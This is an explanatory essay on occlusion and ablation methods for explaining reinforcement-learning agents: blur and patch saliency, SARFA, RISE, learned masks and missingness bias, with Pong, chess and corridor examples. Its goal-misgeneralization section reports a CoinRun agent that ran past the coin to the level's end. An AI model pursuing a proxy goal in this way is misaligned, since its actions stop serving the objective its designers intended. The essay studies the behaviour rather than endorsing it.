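# Do Occlusion and Ablation Reveal What a Reinforcement-Learning Agent Relies On and Values?

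## What does it mean to remove part of an agent's observation?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many such agents choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why it chose one action over another. Occlusion and ablation are closely related ways of finding out. An investigator hides or overwrites part of what the agent observes, runs the network again and records how much its output changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the altered part mattered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 32 works that explain an agent's action with a picture of the important regions of its input. Ten of the 32 produce that picture by altering the input in this way.

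Whether the supposition holds depends on what the hiding does to the input, and on what "mattered" means.

### One frame of Pong

Most experiments of this kind use Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s, of which Pong is the simplest. The agent moves a paddle up and down on the right of the screen while a fixed program moves the paddle on the left (Lu, Xia and colleagues, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). A player scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent has six actions: up, down and stay, each with or without the fire button.

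A frame from the middle of a Pong rally shows two paddles, a ball and the score. It is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that most researchers use to run Atari games. This frame is the agent's *observation*, the input it receives at one step. The console draws the frame from the *game state*, variables such as the positions of the ball and paddles, which it keeps in 128 bytes of working memory. A researcher can therefore change the frame by editing the state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues overwrote the memory cell for the opponent's height so that the left paddle stood still, and the console drew the altered game as usual.

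The state also includes information that is missing from the frame. A single frame does not show which way the ball is flying, and *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) points out that no network can detect velocity from one frame. Designers work around this by giving the network the last few frames together (often four) or a memory that it carries from step to step.

From the observation the agent computes its *policy*, a probability for each action. For the frozen frame this might be 0.90 for up, 0.06 for stay and 0.04 for down. After each action the game returns a *reward*, a single number. In Pong it is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time, which is nearly always. Many agents also compute a *value estimate*, a prediction of the reward still to come:

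V ≈ expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Some agents estimate this discounted sum separately for each available action.

A state can bring little immediate reward and still have a high value because it usually leads to states with high reward, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. For example, when the ball has just passed the opponent's paddle but has not yet left the screen, the reward is still 0, but a good value estimate is already close to 1.

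In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied agents that use one network to produce both the policy and the value estimate. The network's last layer has one unit for each action and one for the value estimate. A change in the agent's output can therefore be a change in the policy, the value estimate, or both.

### What goes in the hole

*Occlusion* means covering, blurring or overwriting part of an observation, typically a patch of pixels. *Ablation* means removing a whole feature or input channel, such as the opponent's coordinates from an agent that receives a list of positions instead of an image. Some researchers also use "ablation" for removing units inside a network, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists a method called "feature ablation" that trains a separate model without the feature. Here, ablation always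 means removing an input to an agent that has already been trained.

A trained network takes a fixed number of inputs, so an investigator who removes part of a frame has to put something in its place, called the *fill*. Covert and colleagues brought 26 explanation methods under one scheme and found that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it condenses the results into a statement about each feature. The fills they list include zeros, default values, blurs, values drawn from a probability distribution and patches from a generative model. For game-playing agents, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) mentions changed pixel colours, grey masks, blurs and the background colour of the game. After filling a region, the investigator uses a formula to turn the change in output into an importance score for that region.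 Colouring the regions by their scores gives a *saliency map*.

The network receives the fill as part of the picture, so even a plain fill is not neutral. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square pasted over part of a photograph, which adds a colour and four edges and might make an image classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant. They therefore preferred a blur. Blurring the ball in Pong smears its pixels, which is intended to make the policy less certain where the ball is.

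A blur is gentler than a grey square, but it too changes only the picture. As Atrey and colleagues describe it, the game state produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into scores for the actions, and the agent uses the scores to select an action. A saliency method changes the pixels directly. The ball stays where it was in the console's memory, so the network receives a picture that the game would not have drawn from that memory. They say that such edits are not "naturalistic" and that the function the network has learned may not be well defined on the edited pictures.

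The network returns an answer for any array of numbers of the right size, but training adjusted its answers only for the kinds of frame that came up in training. An input of any other kind is an *off-distribution input*, and the network's response to it is a by-product of what it learned from other inputs.

Almost any picture that someone might paint by hand is one that the console will never draw. A frame has 33,600 pixels with 128 possible colours each, which allows 2²³⁵²⁰⁰ pictures, but the console's 128 bytes of memory have only 2¹⁰²⁴ possible contents.

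Some removals still produce familiar frames. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues note in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that the ball in Atari Pong flickers, so painting over it with the background colour may give a frame much like some that the agent saw in training. Painting over the opponent with the same colour in the middle of a rally gives a much stranger frame. A saliency map does not show which removals produced unfamiliar frames.

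### From a changed output to a value

People who look at a saliency map rarely stop at "the output changed". Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps, and every one of them took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. Written out in full, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The agent's output changed when the feature was gone.
2. So the agent relies on the feature.
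3. So the agent values the feature.

The main mistake to avoid in step 1, the measurement, is forgetting which output changed. This is easy to do with the value estimate, because its name suggests that it shows what the agent is after. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where it did not. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a running and jumping game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then let the agent pass through the wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Someone who occluded parts of the screen and measured only the value estimate would have been studying a quantity that the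 agent's actions did not follow.

In step 2, an agent *relies* on a feature if its actions depend on the feature's value across observations it could actually encounter. A Pong agent that plays the same way whatever the score display shows does not rely on the score. But if we cover the digits with a grey block, the network may react to the block's edge much as it would to a ball near the top of the court. Its output then changes, and the map highlights the score. In that case step 1 is true but step 2 is false, because the agent was reacting to the block. The method doesn't rule this out, and we would need experiments to find out how often it happens with real agents.

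Step 3 is a different kind of claim because it concerns what the agent values. To *value* a thing here means to act to bring it about, even when circumstances change. An agent can depend heavily on a feature without valuing it, because the feature may serve only as a cue.

Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose policies are readable decision trees, so a person can see what goes into a choice without removing anything. Their Pong agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. It could do so because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. Since the ball flickers and the paddle does not, the paddle may well be the more dependable guide to where the ball is. The agent relies on the opponent's paddle, but this doesn't mean it is trying to bring that paddle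 to any particular height.

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately created an even plainer cue. They trained networks to copy an expert agent's moves and encoded the expert's most probable move in a few pixels at the top of each frame. Their saliency maps highlighted these "hint pixels". The networks used the hint to predict the expert's move, but it would be odd to call the hint their goal.

The CoinRun agent shows how to test what an agent values. In training, the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent collected it again and again, just as an agent that valued coins would. Its behaviour differed from that of such an agent only when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. It then generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication.

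### An agent in a corridor

Networks that play Atari games are too large for anyone to know in advance what removing part of the observation should show. A much smaller, invented agent avoids this problem because its whole policy can be written on one line.

The agent stands in the middle of a corridor and makes one choice, left or right. There is a coin at one end, and someone has painted an arrow on the wall. The observation consists of two numbers:

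- x₁ is the side the coin is on, −1 for left and +1 for right.
- x₂ is the side the arrow points to, with the same code.

In training, the arrow always points to the coin, so the agent sees only two observations, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1). The input format also allows 0, which means "missing", but 0 never occurs in training.

After training, the agent goes right with probability

P(right) = σ(4x₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

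The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the coin on the right, P(right) is σ(4), or about 0.982. With the coin on the left, P(right) is σ(−4), or about 0.018, so the agent nearly always walks to the coin in both cases.

The formula shows that the agent relies on the coin's side and not on the arrow, since x₂ does not appear in it. Watching the agent in training would never have revealed this, because any policy whose two weights add up to 4 behaves identically as long as coin and arrow agree. For example, σ(4x₂) follows the arrow and ignores the coin, and σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) gives the two equal weight. To tell these policies apart, an investigator has to present an observation that training did not contain.

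One way to do that is to reverse the arrow. The agent has never seen a corridor like this, but it could encounter one, and it has many times seen each of the two numbers it would receive. The other way is to set one of the features to 0. The formula still works with a 0, but no corridor with a coin and an arrow in it produces that value.

The formula σ(4x₁) doesn't establish whether the agent values the coin, because it gives only the probability of a single choice from the middle of the corridor. An agent that valued the coin would also turn round if someone carried the coin to the other end after the agent had set off, and would look for a way past a locked door. We can't determine from the formula whether the corridor agent would do these things.

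## How do occlusion methods turn a removal into a score?

The corridor agent's formula shows directly how much the coin counts. A network that plays Pong gives only one set of numbers before a removal and another after it, so an investigator needs a rule that turns the difference into one score per region. Several rules are in use, and they can give very different results. On the frame worked through below, three of them lead to three different conclusions about the same two regions.

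Saliency maps are one of the most common ways to explain what an agent does, and Saulières calls them "fashionable" in a survey of papers up to 2024. Of the 90 works in the survey that explain an agent's choice of a single action, more than a third use saliency maps. Only five use a counterfactual state, a realistic variation on the scene that would have led the agent to act differently.

### A patch that slides across the picture

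The oldest rule comes from image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or guessed from the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

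Researchers now call this procedure *occlusion sensitivity*. An agent's frame has no correct label, so they track the action that the agent chose. Take an agent that estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a on a frame s. The importance of a patch is then

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where â is the action chosen on the original frame and s′ is the frame with the patch covered. If the value of going up was 2.0 and falls to 0.5, the patch scores 1.5.

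Zeiler and Fergus gave no equation for the score, so later researchers had to supply one. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used S = 1 − Q(s′, â), which they took from a software package. This ranks the patches in the same order as the drop in Q-value, Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â), because Q(s, â) is the same for every patch on a frame.

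Sliding patches are still used, though not always with this score. *CondenseVLA* (2026) slides a patch over a robot controller's camera images and measures how much the direction of an internal feature vector changes, using 1 − cos(f, f′). The resulting map shows which parts of the image affect the network's internal representation, but covering those parts might not change how the robot moves. The method also rescales each map separately, so the same colour can stand for a large change in one frame and a small one in the next.

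### Blurring an Atari frame

Greydanus and colleagues shrink each frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels and, for a location (i, j), build an altered frame:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a round mask whose values fade from close to 1 at (i, j) to 0 farther away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The altered frame therefore shows the blurred copy near (i, j) and the original everywhere else.

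Unlike the grey square they rejected, the soft blur leaves no edge and changes nothing on a plain stretch of court. The main alternative is to compute the gradient, which is how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. They objected that following the gradient tends to lead to images that no longer look like anything real, whereas a person can picture what a blur means.

However, a blur may remove too little. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) observed in *RISE* that a good image classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used a constant colour instead when they wanted to delete information.

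With the altered frame in hand, Greydanus and colleagues run the network again and compare its *logits*. These are the raw numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities with the softmax function: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. For logits z before the blur and z′ after it,

S(policy) = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over all actions a

S(value) = ½ (V − V′)²

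where V is the value estimate. They chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper. The location moves in steps of five pixels, so one frame needs 16 × 16 = 256 altered copies. They overlay the policy map on the game in blue and the value map in red, and the two often highlight very different regions.

The blur affects only the current frame, so whatever these agents stored in memory from earlier frames stays intact. A low score can therefore mean that the agent does not use information from the region, or that it had already stored that information.

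### What the maps suggested about Pong and Breakout

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball was approaching, the policy map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted only the ball. These maps led Greydanus and colleagues to abandon their first explanation, based on watching the agent play, that it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

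They reasoned that because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, an agent that has learned a precise series of moves needs little information from each frame. They took the map as evidence that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was not robust.

The measurement shows only that blurring the ball in the current frame hardly changed the logits. The agent had seen a sharp ball in the previous frame and may have remembered where it was heading. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory values by 1%, which changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. That would fit an agent that uses its memory of the ball to position the paddle, but they point out that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

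In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and breaks bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the site of the future tunnel to stand out in the value map from early in the game, but the map was faint at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept highlighting that area for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunnel claim by changing the game itself.

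This conclusion is based mainly on the value map. In the same game, the trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle. So the maps suggest that the agent's reward prediction depended on the tunnel region, but they don't show that the agent was steering the ball there.

The maps were perhaps most useful when they prompted an independent check. In Ms. Pac-Man, weak agents responded little when the blur covered ghosts they should have fled. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

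### Removing a whole object

A sliding patch or a round blur may cover half a ghost and some of the corridor behind it. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, proposed removing one complete object at a time. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and notes where it fits. It then paints the object over with the background colour and computes

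w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is the frame without the object. This is the occlusion-sensitivity formula with an object in place of the patch. A frame has far fewer objects than patch positions, so it also needs far fewer runs.

Iyer and colleagues keep the sign of the score. They call an object "good" if w is positive, because the agent predicts more reward with it than without it, and "bad" if w is negative, as it might be for a nearby ghost. These labels describe only the reward the agent predicts. An object that raises the value of every action by the same amount can have a large positive w without affecting which action the agent picks.

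In a test of whether people could make sense of the maps, forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps evidently carried some information about the play, but people could not extract much of it.

### Scoring only the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, used a chess position to criticise the blur method and object saliency. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but deleting it lowers the value of every move White could make, so both scores mark it as important. A score that adds up changes over all actions also marks a black pawn on c6, because deleting the pawn makes another bishop move more attractive, even though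 the value of the chosen move stays the same.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), handles the two problems separately. It first applies the softmax function to the Q-values, which gives every action a share P(s, a), and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The queen gets a Δp near 0, because a uniform drop in value leaves the shares alone. SARFA then sets the chosen action aside, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how far the removal shifts them:

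D = Σ P′ᵣ ln(P′ᵣ / Pᵣ), K = 1 / (1 + D)

Pᵣ and P′ᵣ are these shares before and after the removal. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the balance among the other actions stays the same, and K is then 1. The more the balance shifts, the closer K gets to 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Puri and colleagues describe S as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula guarantees this only if Δp is positive. If a removal makes the agent more confident in its move, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful.

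### One frame, three verdicts

Suppose a Pong agent can go up, stay or go down, and its network returns one number for each action. An investigator covers the ball, uncovers it, and then covers the digits that show the game score. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Frame | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball covered | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits covered | 0 | −1 | −2 |

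The agent chooses up on the original frame. To compare the methods, we can treat the three numbers as both Q-values and logits. Huber and colleagues did the same when they applied the blur method's formula to agents that output only Q-values.

Occlusion sensitivity uses only the first column. The value of up falls by 2 in both cases, so the ball and the digits tie.

The squared-logit score uses all three columns. Covering the ball gives a score of ½ × 2² = 2, and covering the digits gives ½ × (2² + 2² + 2²) = 6.

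In SARFA, the action "up" has a share of 0.665 on the original frame and 0.212 with the ball covered, so Δp is 0.453. The value of "stay" is still 1 higher than the value of "down", so D is 0, K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.453 / 1.453, or about 0.62. Covering the digits lowers all three action values by the same amount, so the shares don't change, and Δp and the score are both 0.

| Method | Ball | Digits | Verdict |
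|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Squared-logit score | 2 | 6 | digits matter more |
| SARFA | 0.62 | 0 | only the ball matters |

Covering the ball would make the agent stay instead of going up, but covering the digits would not change the probability that it goes up. SARFA therefore gives the right answer in this example about what the choice of action depended on. The squared-logit score gives the wrong one because adding the same amount to every logit raises the score without changing the policy. However, if the outputs are Q-values and the question is what the agent's forecast of reward depends on, the digits should get a high score.

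Small differences in how a formula is written can change the scores. Puri and colleagues restate the blur method's score with the policy π where the original has logits. Someone who took π to mean probabilities would get 0.17 for the ball and 0 for the digits, the reverse of the original ranking. In their appendix, Huber and colleagues give SARFA's K as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D). With that formula, the ball would score 0 because covering it didn't change the relative probabilities of the other actions.

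SARFA has two quirks. Suppose that covering the ball had produced 0, 0 and 1, so that the agent went down instead of staying. D would then be 0.46 and K 0.68, and the ball's score would drop to 0.55. The ball would influence the choice among all three actions, and it isn't obvious that this should make the ball less important. The score also depends on the units of reward. If we divide every number in the first table by ten, the agent makes the same choices, but the ball's score falls from 0.62 to 0.09. Comparing SARFA scores between agents trained on different reward scales is therefore risky.

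Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who each received fifteen puzzles. Without a map, the players solved 57% of them. With SARFA's maps they solved 72%, with the blur method's score 41%, and with object saliency 25%. Two of the three kinds of map were worse than none. (The paper's text says that object saliency was marginally better than no map, which its own figures contradict.)

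This is good evidence that SARFA picks out the pieces that matter in the position, but those may not be the pieces the program relied on. They probably are for Stockfish, which plays far better than any of the participants. But for an agent that plays well for odd reasons, like the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle, the map that best helps a human player could highlight things the agent doesn't rely on.

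### Hiding many regions at once

SARFA, like the earlier methods, tests one region at a time, which Puri and colleagues list among its limitations. This is a problem when two regions carry the same information. For example, a Pong agent might move correctly as long as it can see either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of 0, even though the agent couldn't move correctly with both covered.

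RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues developed for image classifiers, hides many regions together in random combinations. Each mask starts as a coarse grid, 7 by 7 in their experiments, with every cell switched on or off at random with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the hidden parts to black. The score of a pixel λ is

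S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ), summed over N masks

where f is the output under study, Mₖ(λ) is how much of the pixel mask k lets through, and E[M] is the average of that quantity over all masks. Covert and colleagues point out that, apart from the smoothing, this is just the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

Suppose the agent with two sources of information outputs 1 if it can see the ball or the paddle, and 0 if it can see neither. The output is 1 under every mask that shows the ball, so the ball scores 1, and the paddle scores 1 for the same reason. An empty patch of court scores 0.75, because a quarter of the masks that show it hide both objects. RISE therefore detects a dependence that removing one object at a time misses.

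In a RISE map, a region that contributes nothing, like the empty patch, scores the average output rather than 0, so only differences between regions are meaningful. Estimating those differences takes many runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different kind of saliency method partly because removal methods need so many runs.

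### Training a network to draw the mask

In all these methods, a person decides in advance what shapes to hide. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network, VisionMask, to find the shapes. They first record frames from the agent's play together with the actions it chose. For each frame, VisionMask produces one mask per available action, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The program combines each mask m with the frame s and a fill r:

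s(kept) = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

It also makes the opposite picture, in which the fill replaces the region that the mask had kept. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then runs on both pictures, and training adjusts VisionMask to meet several demands:

- The picture that keeps the chosen action's region should lead the agent to that action, and should favour the action more than the pictures made for other actions do.
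- The opposite picture should leave the agent undecided, with all actions about equally likely.
- The mask should stay small. Otherwise VisionMask could meet the other demands by keeping the entire frame.

VisionMask is trained by showing the agent altered frames. After training, it produces its maps in a single run, without altering the frame. In an earlier version of the paper, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the method as working "without perturbation", which is true only after training.

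Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six games and simulators. One measure was how often the agent still chose its original action when the fill replaced everything the map had not marked. In Super Mario Bros, this happened on 95.9% of frames with VisionMask, 80.5% with RISE, and 16.9% with either SARFA or the blur method. In a motorway-driving simulator, VisionMask and SARFA scored almost the same, at 98.1% and 97.6%.

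The Mario comparison gives VisionMask an advantage over the older methods because it trained on almost exactly this task, while the blur method's maps were not designed to be used as masks. Another learned method, originally built for image classifiers, reached 92.2%, so most of the large gap between VisionMask and the older methods seems to come from whether a method learns its mask.

Other measures were less one-sided. For the *deletion* score, the researchers removed pixels from the most to the least important and tracked how fast the chosen action's probability fell. RISE scored slightly better than VisionMask in Super Mario Bros (18.9 against 20.4, where lower is better), but VisionMask scored better in the other five environments.

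Learned masks show that a limited part of the frame is often enough to make the agent repeat its action, which one-at-a-time scores can't show. But the finding holds only for the fill that surrounds that part, so a learned mask depends on its fill just as much as a sliding patch does. When Zuo and colleagues tried other fills in Super Mario Bros, the *insertion* score, which tracks how fast the action's probability rises as important pixels return, was 67.5 with the background colour and 51.7 with black. The deletion score, by contrast, was best with black.

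The researchers also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, and over 89% of the responses were positive. But the participants didn't rate any other method's maps, and people can find a map helpful even when it is wrong. A more telling example is a frame in which Mario moves left and the mask highlights a piranha plant. When the researchers removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead.

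All of these scores measure only a removal's effect on the agent's immediate output. In a game or a robot task, a changed action also changes what the agent observes next, so a small error may grow or the agent may correct it later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) therefore scores a robot's inputs, such as camera images and instructions, by whether the robot completes the task. It divides a successful run into phases and estimates how much each input contributes in each phase. On 30 simulated tasks, its scores predicted the effect of removals on whole runs better than the immediate change in action did.

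## Does the score show reliance or a reaction to an unfamiliar input?

Each of these scores depends partly on the network's output for an altered observation. If that observation is off-distribution, training did not determine the output, and the score may reflect the network's reaction to an unfamiliar input more than its reliance on the feature.

### Three agents with the same behaviour

We compare the corridor agent, which we call A, with two variants. As before, x₁ is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left.

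- A: P(right) = σ(4x₁)
- B: P(right) = σ(4x₁ − 6(1 − x₁²))
- C: P(right) = σ(4x₁ + 4(1 − x₁²))

The extra term in B and C is 0 whenever x₁ is −1 or +1, so the three agents have the same probabilities in every corridor that could exist, including those where the arrow points the wrong way. They differ only at x₁ = 0, the code for "missing", which no corridor produces.

We now put the coin on the right and overwrite x₁ with 0. The score is the drop in the probability of going right, the action all three agents prefer.

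| Agent | P(right), coin shown | P(right), coin overwritten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |

All three agents rely on the coin equally, since moving it to the left end lowers P(right) to 0.018 for each. Yet someone going by the scores would conclude that B relies on the coin twice as much as A does and that C ignores it. An agent's behaviour in real corridors, including those it trained in, does not determine its score.

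With the coin on the left, B scores −0.02 and C scores 0.96, so the verdicts on them swap. Averaging over both sides solves the problem here, giving 0.48 for all three agents, but only because the coin is on each side equally often. If the coin were on the right 90% of the time, the averages would be 0.48 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.10 for C.

A feature the agent ignores can also get a high score. An agent with P(right) = σ(4x₁ − 8(1 − x₂²)) acts like A in every real corridor, whichever way the arrow points. Overwriting the arrow with 0 lowers P(right) from 0.982 to 0.018, so the arrow scores 0.96.

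These variants are contrived. A network that interpolates smoothly between its outputs for −1 and +1 would output about 0.5 at 0, as A does, and its score would be reasonable. The example proves that the score can be wrong, but only experiments can show how often trained networks resemble B or C.

### Missing information or an unfamiliar picture?

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) raised this problem for a common test of saliency maps that works like the deletion score but tracks a classifier's accuracy. It pointed out that accuracy can fall both because the altered pictures contain less information and because they come from a different distribution than the training pictures. The fall alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

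To separate reliance from a reaction to unfamiliar input, researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a constant colour. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of the intact photographs and 0.5% of the damaged ones. New copies of the network, trained from scratch on photographs with the same kind of damage, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was evidently enough to recognise most of the photographs, so missing information can't explain about 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

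Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) suggest a way to check for unfamiliar inputs to classifiers of tabular data in *BASED-XAI*. They train a model on shuffled labels, so that it learns nothing useful, and treat its accuracy as a floor. If removing features pushes the real model's accuracy below that floor, they suspect unfamiliar inputs. This catches only extreme cases. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time, and the 0.5% accuracy in the experiment above would not have fallen below the floor.

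A second demonstration by Hooker and colleagues is less convincing. They generated artificial data with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and only the four features with non-zero a contain z. All 16 features share the noise η, and each also has its own noise ε. An already trained linear model quickly lost accuracy when the 12 features without z were removed, even though removing them should do no harm. Models retrained without those features lost no accuracy until some of the four informative features were also removed. Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, a ranking can score well on the test by putting the uninformative features first.

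But the original model did rely on the 12 features, even though the new models learned to predict without them. The 12 features contain the shared noise η, so a least-squares model gives them non-zero weights to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four informative features.

### Does it matter why the output changed?

The linear example illustrates a reply by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when an investigator replaces some features of an input to a single trained model and the prediction changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

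This is right, and it is a good reason not to treat a retrained model as a stand-in for the original. But a replacement removes one value and inserts another, and the score doesn't separate the two effects. For agent C, overwriting the coin's position has no effect when the coin is on the right, but we can't infer from this that C does not rely on the coin.

Hase and colleagues add a stronger objection of their own, that these explanations can be "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Someone who reads an importance score expects it to reflect how the model has learned to treat the feature as evidence. A model learns this from its data, but its response to an input unlike any in the data depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's technical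 settings. A saliency map computed from such inputs can therefore partly reflect the random seed, which few people would expect.

Their example uses BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. Suppose they adapt it to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain each answer by replacing the word with a special token that stands for a hidden word and comparing the two outputs. The output for the token is the same every time, and no example in the sentiment data taught the model what it should be. This output plays the same role as P(right) at x₁ = 0 in the corridor. It is not entirely arbitrary, because BERT learned to guess hidden words in its earlier, general training, but that training did not teach it which sentiment to assign to a hidden word.

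To see how much the fill matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model on two text datasets, each with a different random seed. They then removed the same randomly chosen parts of each text in five ways. With BERT on one of the datasets, replacing the removed parts with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the special token. The missing words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the fill. Models also trained on incomplete texts were up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts than models trained only on complete ones.

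How serious the objection is depends on what the score is used for. An engineer who expects dirt on a robot's camera wants to know how the controller responds to a covered patch, even if training never included one, so the response to the unfamiliar input is the right thing to measure. The objection applies when someone presents the same score as a measure of what the agent relies on in its normal observations.

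### What black patches do to classifiers

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, coined the term *missingness bias* for a systematic shift in a model's output caused by the fill itself. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As more patches went black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This is understandable, since scattered black squares make a photograph look a little like a crossword.

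By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of the network's new answers were unrelated to what was still visible. We would expect them to be related if missing information were the only problem. The network also changed its answers quickly when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first.

For comparison, they used a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a list, so an investigator can drop a patch without putting anything in its place. The transformer kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing, and when its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. The two networks differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would not establish the cause. But training a ResNet on pictures with half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused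 it.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that covers random sets of image regions with a fill colour and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would.

They then removed the highest-ranked regions and counted how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. The rankings came from ResNet-50's own explanation, an explanation made for a copy with a different random seed, an explanation made for the transformer, and a random ordering. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. The deletion scores used to compare VisionMask with RISE on game-playing agents come from the same kind of test and may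 have the same weakness.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found similar shifts in medical models. In one example, a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Transformers can evidently show these shifts too if the investigator paints over patches instead of dropping them.

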